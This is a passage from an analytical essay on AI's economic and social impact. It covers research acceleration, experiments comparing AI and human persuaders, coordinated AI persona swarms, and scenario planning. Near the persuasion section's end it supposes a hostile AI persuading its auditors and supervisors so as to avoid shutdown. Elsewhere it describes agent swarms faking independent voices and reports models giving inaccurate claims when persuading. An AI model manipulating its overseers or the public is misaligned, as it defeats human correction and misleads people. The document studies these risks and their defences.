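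To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or at most about 4% a point.

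The comparison between 9% and 15% depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. If that estimate is right and research effort grew at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a 9% effect would exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the effect of each point is probably increasing, so an average over the past two years may already be out of date.

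In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their conclusion seems right, because the calculation shows which numbers matter, but the published data are too poor to show which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration after it begins. If training a model requires two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency follows the same kind of formula as output in the two-input model. Progress stalls once the process that AI can improve costs almost nothing. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four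 AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra thinking can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Extra thinking also can't easily overcome local opposition to data centres, which stopped at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

AI agents may also be taking the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that help with an apple harvest but pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on a problem where people had already made most of the easy improvements, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps, contestants had made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, each further 1% took people roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, though METR considers this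 estimate very uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions.

An acceleration in AI research might not reach the rest of the economy for some time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones most work requires. AI companies could make rapid progress on problems whose solutions a computer can check, including much of mathematics and programming, while their models remained mediocre at running a building site's office. This progress would matter a great deal for computer security and the balance of power between companies. Its effect on economic growth would depend on whether it also helped produce broader skills.

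### From today's tools to human-level AI

The gains from tools that help with part of a job are a poor guide to the gains when AI can do nearly all of it, because by Amdahl's law most of the speedup comes from automating the last parts. An AI that did half of a job instantly would make the whole job only twice as fast. Someone who expects human-level AI to transform software and someone who expects bottlenecks to prevent this should both predict modest gains while people still do half the work. A 30% rise in software releases therefore isn't strong evidence for either view.

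The studies are more useful as evidence of limits that would remain even if AI could do all remote work. Total use of apps did not rise when more apps appeared, and better AI would not give people more time to use them. The company that doubled its pull requests took ten months to do it, even with willing managers and unlimited access to the tools. Human-level AI might learn a firm's habits faster than engineers learn to use AI, but it would still have to work with old code that nobody fully understands, and customers would still need time to decide whether to trust it.

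Better evidence would come from firms that let AI do every step up to the release, including the review, and measured what customers used or paid for. If they still released only 30% more, the bottlenecks would lie outside remote work, and human-level AI would not remove them. If they released ten times as much and customers used it, that would suggest the gains of 2026 were small mostly because people were still doing some of the steps.

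## What speed, scale and coordination add to human-level persuasion

Persuasion is a useful test of the argument from numbers. A skilled person can persuade others from a computer, and software can do so in a million places at once, but the result depends on listeners, and buying more chips does not increase their number. An AI that writes a hundred arguments still has to find people with time to read them, as it would have to find users for a hundred apps.

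Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do, by any method. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. We can set a lower bound on AI's influence by assuming that a system is only as persuasive as a skilled person, then estimating how much speed, numbers, shared learning and coordination add.

### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. The team used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes,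 and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

The AI systems, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the unpolitical chat. Every human group did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
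|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among participants who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the groups that talked to a human.

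In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the team contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1, their earlier conversations no longer made a measurable difference.

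Two large studies from 2025 also found that AI can change political views. In one of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The conversations shifted opinions by about 9 points on average compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Talking to the AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

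Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. An AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates shifted voters' preferences more than a video advert typically does. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the four experiments. However, Nature Asia (2025) points out that the voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might produce different results.

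Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would be little better than trained people with simple tools at persuading others to act against their own interests. The debaters' defeat seems to count against this prediction but does not refute it, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or consult an AI, and listeners had little to lose by changing a survey answer or giving away part of a £1 bonus.

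### Skill and speed

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues came unusually close to separating human-level ability from what software adds to it. The debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers also tested AI systems limited to roughly the debaters' reply length and response time. By then the debaters had spent eight hours in coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. Without the limits, the AI did 4.2 points better.

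On this evidence, the AI was about as skilled as the best human persuaders in the study, and speed and length added roughly 40% to its effect. It used the extra length to make more checkable claims, about 37 in a conversation when it could write freely and about 12 when it could not. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Asking the model to give plenty of information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling the model about the listener's background and views added less than half a point.

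More speed would not add much to a persuasive conversation. People read about 300 words a minute, so a 300-word reply from an AI takes about a minute to read. If the AI thought 125 times as fast as a person, it could use that minute to prepare a better reply, but the reader could not read it any faster.

Models were less accurate when they focused most on giving information. Across the 2025 study, an automatic check rated 81% of claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate when it used other strategies, but only 62% were when it focused on information. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

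### Persuasion or manipulation?

All these experiments measure persuasion but not how much of it was manipulation, though a few comparisons help with that question. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information in one part of the 2025 study, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with about 10,400 people, that compared chatbots with videos made by people. In the first, the chatbot told some participants it was human and others that it was an AI, and this made no measurable difference to how far they changed their minds.

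Deception therefore seems to have added little, but the persuader also seems to have lost little by it. In the 2026 experiments, participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If listeners respond like this, an honest persuader gets no reward for checking facts, and somebody in a hurry to produce 37 claims may not check them.

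A fast stream of claims might also bypass people's judgement by leaving them no time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether this explained the AI's lead. If it did, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the debaters' and canvassers', because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. But the AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. This indirect evidence suggests that participants thought about at least some of what they read. Overall, the experiments seem to show people changing their minds in response to a lot of information, some of which was wrong.

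### The price of a listener

The first advantage of software is scale, because a campaign that can afford one persuasive conversation can perhaps afford a million. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one American voter, using effects measured about a month after the experiment. At that point, a chatbot and a three-minute video had each raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points.

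An online video advert costs about $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. If adverts worked as well on the public as on people in an experiment, persuading one person would take 20 views and cost $1. But people pay less attention to adverts at home, so Chen and colleagues assumed that adverts there have only 1% of the effect they had in the experiment. On that assumption, persuading one person takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

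A conversation with a chatbot costs more to arrange. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook-style adverts inviting people to talk to one, and 55 people did. Including five cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. Offering a $1 reward lowered this to $2.64, and hiring participants on Prolific would lower it to $2.39. If one conversation in twenty persuades somebody, persuading one person costs between $48 and $74.

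The chatbot looks cheaper than the adverts only because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would retain all of its experimental effect outside the laboratory, while the adverts would retain 1%. They disclose this, and chose 1% because it was the lowest estimate from the twelve experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of persuading somebody with adverts to about $7. If both retained the same share of their effect, the chatbot would cost roughly 50 to 75 times as much as the adverts per person persuaded. Current models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but not 50 times more persuasive.

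AI can change opinions much more cheaply than a person who talks to voters one at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary human persuaders £12 an hour and the listeners about the same, so a 14-minute conversation cost £2.80 for each side. Using an AI saves nearly all of the persuader's wage and moves opinions almost three times as far. Leaving out bonuses and fees, this makes each point of opinion change five or six times cheaper. The result is about the same for the debaters, who earned more but were also more persuasive.

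Most of the remaining cost pays for the listener's time. Running the model accounts for about 2% of the $2.39 for a conversation on Prolific, so if AI became free, the cost of persuading one person would fall from $48 to $47. Much as with planning applications, Amdahl's law limits the savings, because the step that AI makes cheaper was already a small part of the total.

Willing listeners are also scarce. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert with the $1 reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, about 57,000 would change their minds. At the trial's prices this would cost around $4 million, about 0.3% of the $1.35 billion spent on Google and Meta adverts in the 2024 US presidential election. A rich campaign would run out of people who want to talk to its chatbot long before it ran out of money. AI capacity would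 not be the limit either, since the 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's systems were producing each day in 2025 would in principle cover several billion conversations like those in the experiments.

### Constant presence and rapid testing

Speed could help a persuader between conversations as well as during them. A chatbot can answer at any hour, remember what the listener said months ago and resume the conversation when the news changes. This might matter because the effects of a single conversation fade. Suppose each conversation moves somebody 13 points, 40% of any movement remains a month later, and the effects add up. With one conversation a month, the person would eventually be about 22 points from their original view just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next.

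Nobody knows whether effects add up like this. A person who has already heard the best arguments probably gains less from hearing them again, and the 2026 study did not test a long series of conversations on one subject. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes the nearest evidence from real campaigns, an experiment in which 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months. The effect was very small. Adverts can't answer questions, though, so repeated conversations might work better.

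A fast system can also write many versions of a message and test them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, suggest that AI agents with enough feedback could run millions of small experiments and immediately spread the winning versions. The agents could write the versions easily, but they would need an audience to test them on.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that one message moves opinions d points more than another, a tester needs about 16s²/d² listeners for each message, where s measures how much opinions vary for other reasons. If s is 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 256 listeners per message, but detecting a 1-point difference takes 6,400 per message, or 12,800 in total. At $2.39 per listener, the 1-point comparison would cost about $31,000. A million such comparisons would need 12.8 billion listeners, which is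 more than the number of people on Earth.

Measuring clicks is cheaper than measuring opinions, since a popular website collects millions of clicks a day. But a headline that gets clicks does not necessarily change anyone's mind. Rapid testing will therefore improve a system's ability to attract attention much faster than its ability to persuade, though attention is valuable to persuaders who lack it.

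### A million conversations an hour

Steinhardt thinks AI could learn to manipulate people through practice. A system that talks to a million people at once gains a million hours of experience, or about 114 years, every hour. A con artist becomes good at deceiving people after practising on hundreds of victims. An AI could practise on millions because copies of a model can share what they learn, and Steinhardt expects that its skills could far exceed any person's.

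An AI system can learn persuasion from its conversations only if it has data on whether they changed anyone's mind. In ordinary use, a chatbot receives only what people type next, which can be misleading. Someone may write "good point" out of politeness, or argue to the end and then vote differently a month later. To learn from the conversation, the system would need to know what the person believed before and after it, and would need a comparison group to estimate what they would have come to believe anyway.

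In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would persuade someone most, using 56,283 conversations in which participants had rated their opinions before and after. At each turn, another model wrote at least a dozen replies and the trained model picked one. The conversations lasted about nine minutes each, or nearly a year in total. A system talking to a million people at once would collect as much conversation in half a minute, but it would not collect the before-and-after ratings used to train the model.

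The year of practice helped modestly, adding 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available models and about 0.6 points to that of models from the leading companies. Training models to imitate the 9,000 or so most persuasive conversations made no clear difference. Hackenburg and colleagues think a better method could gain more, since theirs could only choose among replies a model had already written in a given style. With a hundred times as much data the gain might be much larger, but these results are not evidence of the enormous skills Steinhardt has in mind.

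Experience seems to have limited value for people too. The professional canvassers in the 2026 study had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament winners, who had held about 13 each. Coaching made the debaters one point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. The canvassers were used to talking face to face, so some of their skill may not have shown in text. Still, if people learn so little from 10,000 conversations, an AI may learn less from a million than we would expect from the 114-year figure.

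Steinhardt's example of the con artist is a good one because con artists get excellent feedback. The victim either pays or does not, usually within days, and a payment is a much clearer signal than an opinion. Sales and fundraising provide similar feedback. Cursor's programming tool learns from whether users accept its suggestions, and a system that sold insurance could learn from whether customers buy a policy. Learning at scale is therefore a more plausible danger for fraud and high-pressure selling than for slow changes in political belief, where the outcome arrives late and has many causes.

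### Agreement that only looks independent

People often judge a claim by how many others accept it, and this is usually sensible. Suppose you think a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and that a stranger's opinion on such matters is right 60% of the time. If one stranger vouches for the rumour, the odds that it is true rise from even to 1.5 to 1. If ten strangers vouch for it independently, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and you can be 98% sure. But if the ten strangers are really accounts run by one person, they provide no more evidence than one stranger would, and you should be at most 60% sure.

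Faking such agreement used to take either a lot of staff or crude copying. In the swarm paper, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues describe how AI could make it cheap. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common aim in different words, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of such personas. Some might sound like pensioners and others like students, and they might appear in communities that otherwise agree on very little, so a reader who checked several places would find the same opinion in all of them.

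Coordinating many personas partly avoids the problem of limited attention. A reader needs a minute to take in one long reply from a chatbot, but only a second to notice that thousands of people seem to like a post. The reader responds to the number of personas, an effect that better or faster arguments could not produce, so no single persona has to be very persuasive.

A swarm might also do damage without persuading anybody. Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to harass journalists and officials until they withdraw from public life. Others may write mainly to influence AI models. The pro-Russian Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. If this works, people would later read the claims in answers from a chatbot they trust.

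Much of this is prediction, as Schroeder and colleagues say. The 700 or so AI agents that joined an unauthorised attack acted together, but they were not trying to pass as separate people. That may be difficult for copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes and might have similar habits. This similarity makes copies easy to coordinate but could also make them easier to detect. Operators can reduce it by varying the instructions or mixing several models, so detection methods will have to adapt.

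In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, the best-known case from before current AI, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite it to show that human operators were slow and expensive. But reach seems to have been at least as much of a problem as labour. Better writing alone would not have put the posts in front of the other 99%, so a swarm of AI agents would also have to be better at finding an audience.

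If people learn that much of what they read online comes from swarms, they may stop treating the number of accounts that share a view as evidence for it. They might rely more on newspapers and people they know. That would weaken the swarms, but it would also make it harder for an unknown person to be heard when they say something true. Schroeder and colleagues propose better detection and stronger ways of proving that an account belongs to a real person. They add that requiring real names would endanger dissidents who need anonymity.

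### What happened in elections

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study the media and misinformation, think people have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. They reviewed the 2024 elections, for which some commentators had predicted disaster, and concluded that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more than AI. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* describes one of the real incidents, in which up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. But it also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed any results.

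Simon and Altay had expected this because mass persuasion rarely works, whoever attempts it. They cite Kalla and Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on American general elections and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Another nine experiments had the same result. When researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Most voters have long-standing loyalties and see far more messages than they can pay attention to.

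This is strong evidence about adverts and brief contact from campaigns, but weaker evidence about conversations with AI, which hardly featured in the 2024 campaigns. Simon and Altay also published their review five months before the experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which AI did shift people's preferences between candidates. However, the participants in those experiments had agreed to take part, whereas a busy voter can close the window after one message. The field and laboratory experiments are probably both right, because the laboratory ones measure persuasion when people are paying full attention and the field ones measure it when they aren't.

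Even where AI does persuade people, rival campaigns might cancel each other out. If both parties in an election have equally good systems and reach the same voters, neither gains much. These experiments don't test this directly, because each participant heard only one side at a time. The effect seems plausible in national elections, where parties quickly copy each other's methods. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest groups could match malicious swarms, because honest groups won't use fake personas and social media tend to reward outrage over calm correction. The effect also doesn't apply to fraud, because nobody argues the other side to the victim.

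AI suppliers might gain even if the campaigns cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that a supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for. Two parties with equal access to one company's model would then both depend on that company's choices.

### Listeners who need no recruiting

Scarce attention is a problem mainly for persuaders who have to find an audience, and an AI company already has one. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, says that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections. A company that wanted to influence its users would pay only the five cents for running the model. If the effect were the same as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it could persuade somebody for $1.

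The true figure would be higher, because users looking for a polling station did not request a debate on immigration. They might also notice and complain, and the company could lose customers. But a small slant in the answers to users' own questions would be harder to spot than an uninvited argument. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, and a company that already has users would not have to pay to build that trust.

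A persuader may also need to change only a few minds. Suppose a nine-member committee will reject a proposal by five votes to four, and an adviser can talk to each of the five opponents privately. If each has a 2.5% chance of changing sides, the chance that at least one does is 12%. A more persuasive adviser who doubled each opponent's chance to 5% would raise that to 23%. These invented chances are deliberately far below the 48% of opponents who changed sides in the 2026 study, because those participants had nothing at stake. An effect too small to matter in a national campaign could decide the committee's vote, and the cost per persuaded person would hardly matter to anyone who wanted the proposal to pass.

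Important people are harder to persuade than the participants in these studies. They usually know the subject, have advisers, and may refuse to talk to a stranger's chatbot. In the 2026 study, the AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue, and still led by 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the AI competed against strangers, and might not do as well against someone the listener knows and trusts.

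The objection that participants in experiments are paid to listen does not apply to people who supervise AI, because they are paid to listen too. An auditor who checks whether a system is safe has to read its explanations, and a manager has to read its reports. An AI with aims that its owners did not share could try to persuade these few people instead of the public. Karnofsky's hostile AIs might protect themselves this way, by persuading whoever can shut them down.

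Supervisors have defences that Prolific users lacked. They can take a week to decide, check claims against other records, or ask a second system to look for errors. They can also limit how much the AI writes and how fast it replies. In the 2026 study, these two limits together reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of the coached debaters. A company loses most of these defences if it makes its staff approve hundreds of reports a day.

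### Which advantages multiply

For mass persuasion, the number of listeners matters more than the persuader's skill. A system that moves people 13 points instead of 8 has about 1.6 times the effect per conversation, while one that talks to 100 million people instead of 100,000 has a thousand times as many conversations. Scale therefore multiplies human-level persuasion, but only for those who already have an audience or can attract one cheaply, because others soon run out of people willing to listen.

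Speed within a conversation gives a limited gain, about 4 points in the best test, and people's reading speed leaves little room for more. Practice on millions of people could add more where each attempt quickly ends in a payment or a refusal. In politics, the gains are likely to stay small until someone can measure changes of mind as cheaply as clicks.

Coordination is the hardest to judge. It could multiply the influence of ordinary messages, because people count voices much faster than they assess arguments, but this works only while they believe the voices are independent. No experiment on swarms is comparable to the studies of single chatbots, which covered thousands of conversations. A useful experiment would show people the same claim from one account, from a hundred accounts run together by AI agents, and from a hundred real strangers, then measure their beliefs again months later.

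## What scenarios and forecasts can and cannot settle

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before researchers can run most of the experiments that would inform those decisions. Planners often rely on scenarios or forecasts instead. A labour ministry could use a scenario to find out whether its training courses would help if most bookkeepers lost their jobs within two years. It would need a forecast to judge how much of its budget to spend preparing for that possibility.

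### How planners build scenarios

A team that builds scenarios usually starts with the things it can't predict. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the office first built in 2023, with the help of over 70 experts, in four steps:

1. The team looked for factors that would matter a great deal to the future of AI and were hard to predict, such as how capable the systems would become and how widely people would use them. It chose five.
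2. For each factor, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.
3. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and rejected the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.
4. The team wrote a story for each of the five.

For the 2026 set, the office separated job losses from adoption, because firms might use AI everywhere without dismissing many people. There are now six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global co-operation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each.

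A ministry can test a plan against each scenario. Suppose it intends to retrain 50,000 office workers a year for other office jobs. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI mainly replaces people in the most junior jobs, so the plan might be large enough. In Transformation Economy, AI has displaced a large proportion of cognitive workers by 2030, and the ministry would be training people for jobs that were also disappearing. The test shows that the plan depends on there being other office jobs to move to, but not how likely either scenario is.

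In two of the five scenarios, AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform, which is roughly human level. In Augmented Growth, laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, commercial pressure pushes people out of most tasks and much of the profit goes overseas. The office therefore considers it plausible that the same ability could have very different effects on workers. Neither effect is small, though, so these scenarios are not evidence against a lower bound on the size of the impact.

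### What each exercise varies

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a narrower set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI could do in 2030 under four rates of progress. If progress stalls, AI can do many tasks that take people hours, but needs a lot of help. If progress slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a month, and if progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues score each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation.

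AI 2027 comes from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In the scenario, AI takes over coding completely and then advances to superintelligence during 2027.

| Exercise | What varies | What it holds fixed or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Very little, since it develops one view of AI progress in detail | A leading company's decision to automate its own research |
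| Hobbs and colleagues | The rate of progress and the mix of abilities | Most effects on society, which it leaves to later work |
| Government Office for Science | Capability and five other factors | The UK government's response, which it leaves out so that departments can test their own |

Only the OECD's scenarios describe in much detail what form AI might take. They include variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", in which progress continues but the systems have a different mix of skills. A ministry that wants to know which jobs to worry about would find these variants useful, but it would have to work out the effects on employment itself.

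The British scenarios cover the effects in much more depth, but they generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. The Government Office for Science admits that very capable AI could spread slowly if laws, habits or organisations hindered it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this future, but none of the five scenarios describes it, so a department that used only these five would never test its plan against it.

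Scenarios can also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and considered it plausible that AI capabilities would plateau at roughly their level at that time. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the one they described.

### Why a detailed story is not evidence

Adding an explanation to a story can't make it more likely, though it often makes it seem more likely. Compare two statements about 2032. One is that most British accountants have lost their jobs. The other is that a Chinese company has released a very cheap AI accountant, the big firms have stopped hiring graduates, Parliament has relaxed the rules on audits, and most British accountants have lost their jobs. The longer statement can't be more likely, since the shorter one is true whenever the longer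 one is. Many readers will still find the longer one easier to believe because it explains why the jobs were lost, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Adding details to a scenario quickly makes it less likely. If ten events must happen in order, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its author can think each step is likely and still expect the whole to be wrong. A ministry can use even an unlikely scenario to test whether its training courses would cope if accountants lost their jobs, because that could happen in many other ways. But a reader who finds each month of AI 2027 convincing may wrongly conclude that events will probably happen that way.

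A scenario may deserve some trust because its author has been right before. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, who also helped write AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that one could mistake the earlier scenario for a "basically reasonable history" of the following four years. This is evidence of Kokotajlo's judgement, which is a better reason to take AI 2027 seriously than its detail. But it is only one success, and people are more likely to remember an old scenario if it came true.

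### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Planners who can't agree on probabilities can look for a robust choice, a policy that does acceptably well across many possible futures rather than best in one. Robert Lempert, of the US research organisation RAND, has developed a method for finding one. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast. Analysts who use the method take a proposed plan and test it by computer in a very large number of possible futures, looking for the conditions in which it fails. Planners can then try to repair it.

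An invented example with only three futures shows how such a choice can work. AI's effect on jobs may be slow, middling or fast, and the ministry can prepare now or wait. The costs below, in arbitrary units, include the ministry's spending and the damage if it is not ready.

| | Slow future | Middle future | Fast future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 40 | 30 |

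The regret of a choice in some future is its cost minus the cost of the best choice for that future. Waiting is best in the slow future, so a ministry that prepared has a regret of 2 there. Preparing is best in the other two futures, so its regret in those is zero. A ministry that waited has a regret of 1 in the middle future (6 − 5) and 30 in the fast one (40 − 10). A ministry that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should therefore prepare.

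The answer depends on the numbers. If preparing had a regret of 35 in the slow future, perhaps because the ministry had built colleges that nobody needed, that would be its largest regret. The largest regret from waiting would still be 30, so the same rule would now favour waiting.

The ministry can also check how much the missing probabilities matter. Suppose only the slow and fast futures are possible. With the original costs, preparing is cheaper on average if the fast future has more than a 1 in 16 chance, so someone who puts that chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 70% can agree to prepare. With the cost of 35, preparing is cheaper on average only above 54%, and those two people would disagree. Under the regret rule, the ministry would wait even if everyone thought the fast future 90% likely, which seems wrong.

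The ministry may be able to avoid the problem by designing the courses now and starting to teach only when an agreed warning sign appears, such as a sharp fall in the hiring of junior staff. Suppose this plan costs 1, 5 and 16 in the three futures. Its largest regret is then 6, which is slightly more than that of full preparation at the original costs, but far less than that of either alternative if unneeded colleges would cost 35. The plan works only if the warning comes early enough to act on.

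Planners still have to make some judgements of probability, because they must choose which futures to include in the table. If one official adds a future in which waiting costs 1,000, preparing will come out ahead almost regardless of what else is in the table. Colleagues who object that this future is too unlikely to include are making a judgement about probability. The method seems most useful when people broadly agree on what could happen but disagree about how likely each outcome is.

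Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that this approach can also repair communication between policy experts, decision-makers and the public. At the original costs, a follower of Karnofsky and a follower of Narayanan could both vote to prepare without first resolving their disagreement.

RAND researchers have applied similar ideas to advanced AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six types of strategy and recommend starting with "no-regret" steps. Strictly speaking, a no-regret step is at least as good as the alternatives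 in every future. In the example, preparing isn't a no-regret step, because the ministry loses 2 if the slow future arrives.

### Crossing futures off the table

A lower bound can help with such a decision by ruling out some futures. If the ministry accepts an argument that AI's effect on jobs will be at least as large as in the middle future, it can delete the slow column. The remaining costs are 5 and 10 for preparing and 6 and 40 for waiting. Preparing is now cheaper in every remaining future, so the ministry can choose it without calculating regrets or estimating probabilities. This is true even if preparing would have cost 35 in the slow future.

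An argument that bottlenecks will keep the impact gradual has the opposite effect, because it removes the fast column. Preparing then leads to a loss of 2 or 5, and waiting to a loss of 0 or 6. The largest regret is 2 for preparing and 1 for waiting, so waiting is slightly better by this measure.

Deleting a column is safe only if the premises of the argument hold. Suppose preparing would cost 35 in the slow future, and the premises of the lower bound have a 60% chance of being true. The middle future follows if they are true, and the slow one if they are false. Preparing costs 5 in the middle future, while waiting costs 6 there and nothing in the slow one. On average, preparing then costs 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 5 = 17, and waiting costs 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. A ministry that treated the bound as certain would prepare, which is nearly five times as expensive on average.

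Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes that human-level AI exists, so it can't rule out the British scenario Slow Burn, in which AI still falls short of people at important kinds of thinking in 2030. It also doesn't favor either of two other British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, because a company could run a great many copies of an AI in both. Ruling out one of those two would require a further premise about what employers and lawmakers will do.

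### What the current forecasts are about

Forecasters try to estimate how likely each scenario is. Their dates for human-level AI differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events under different conditions.

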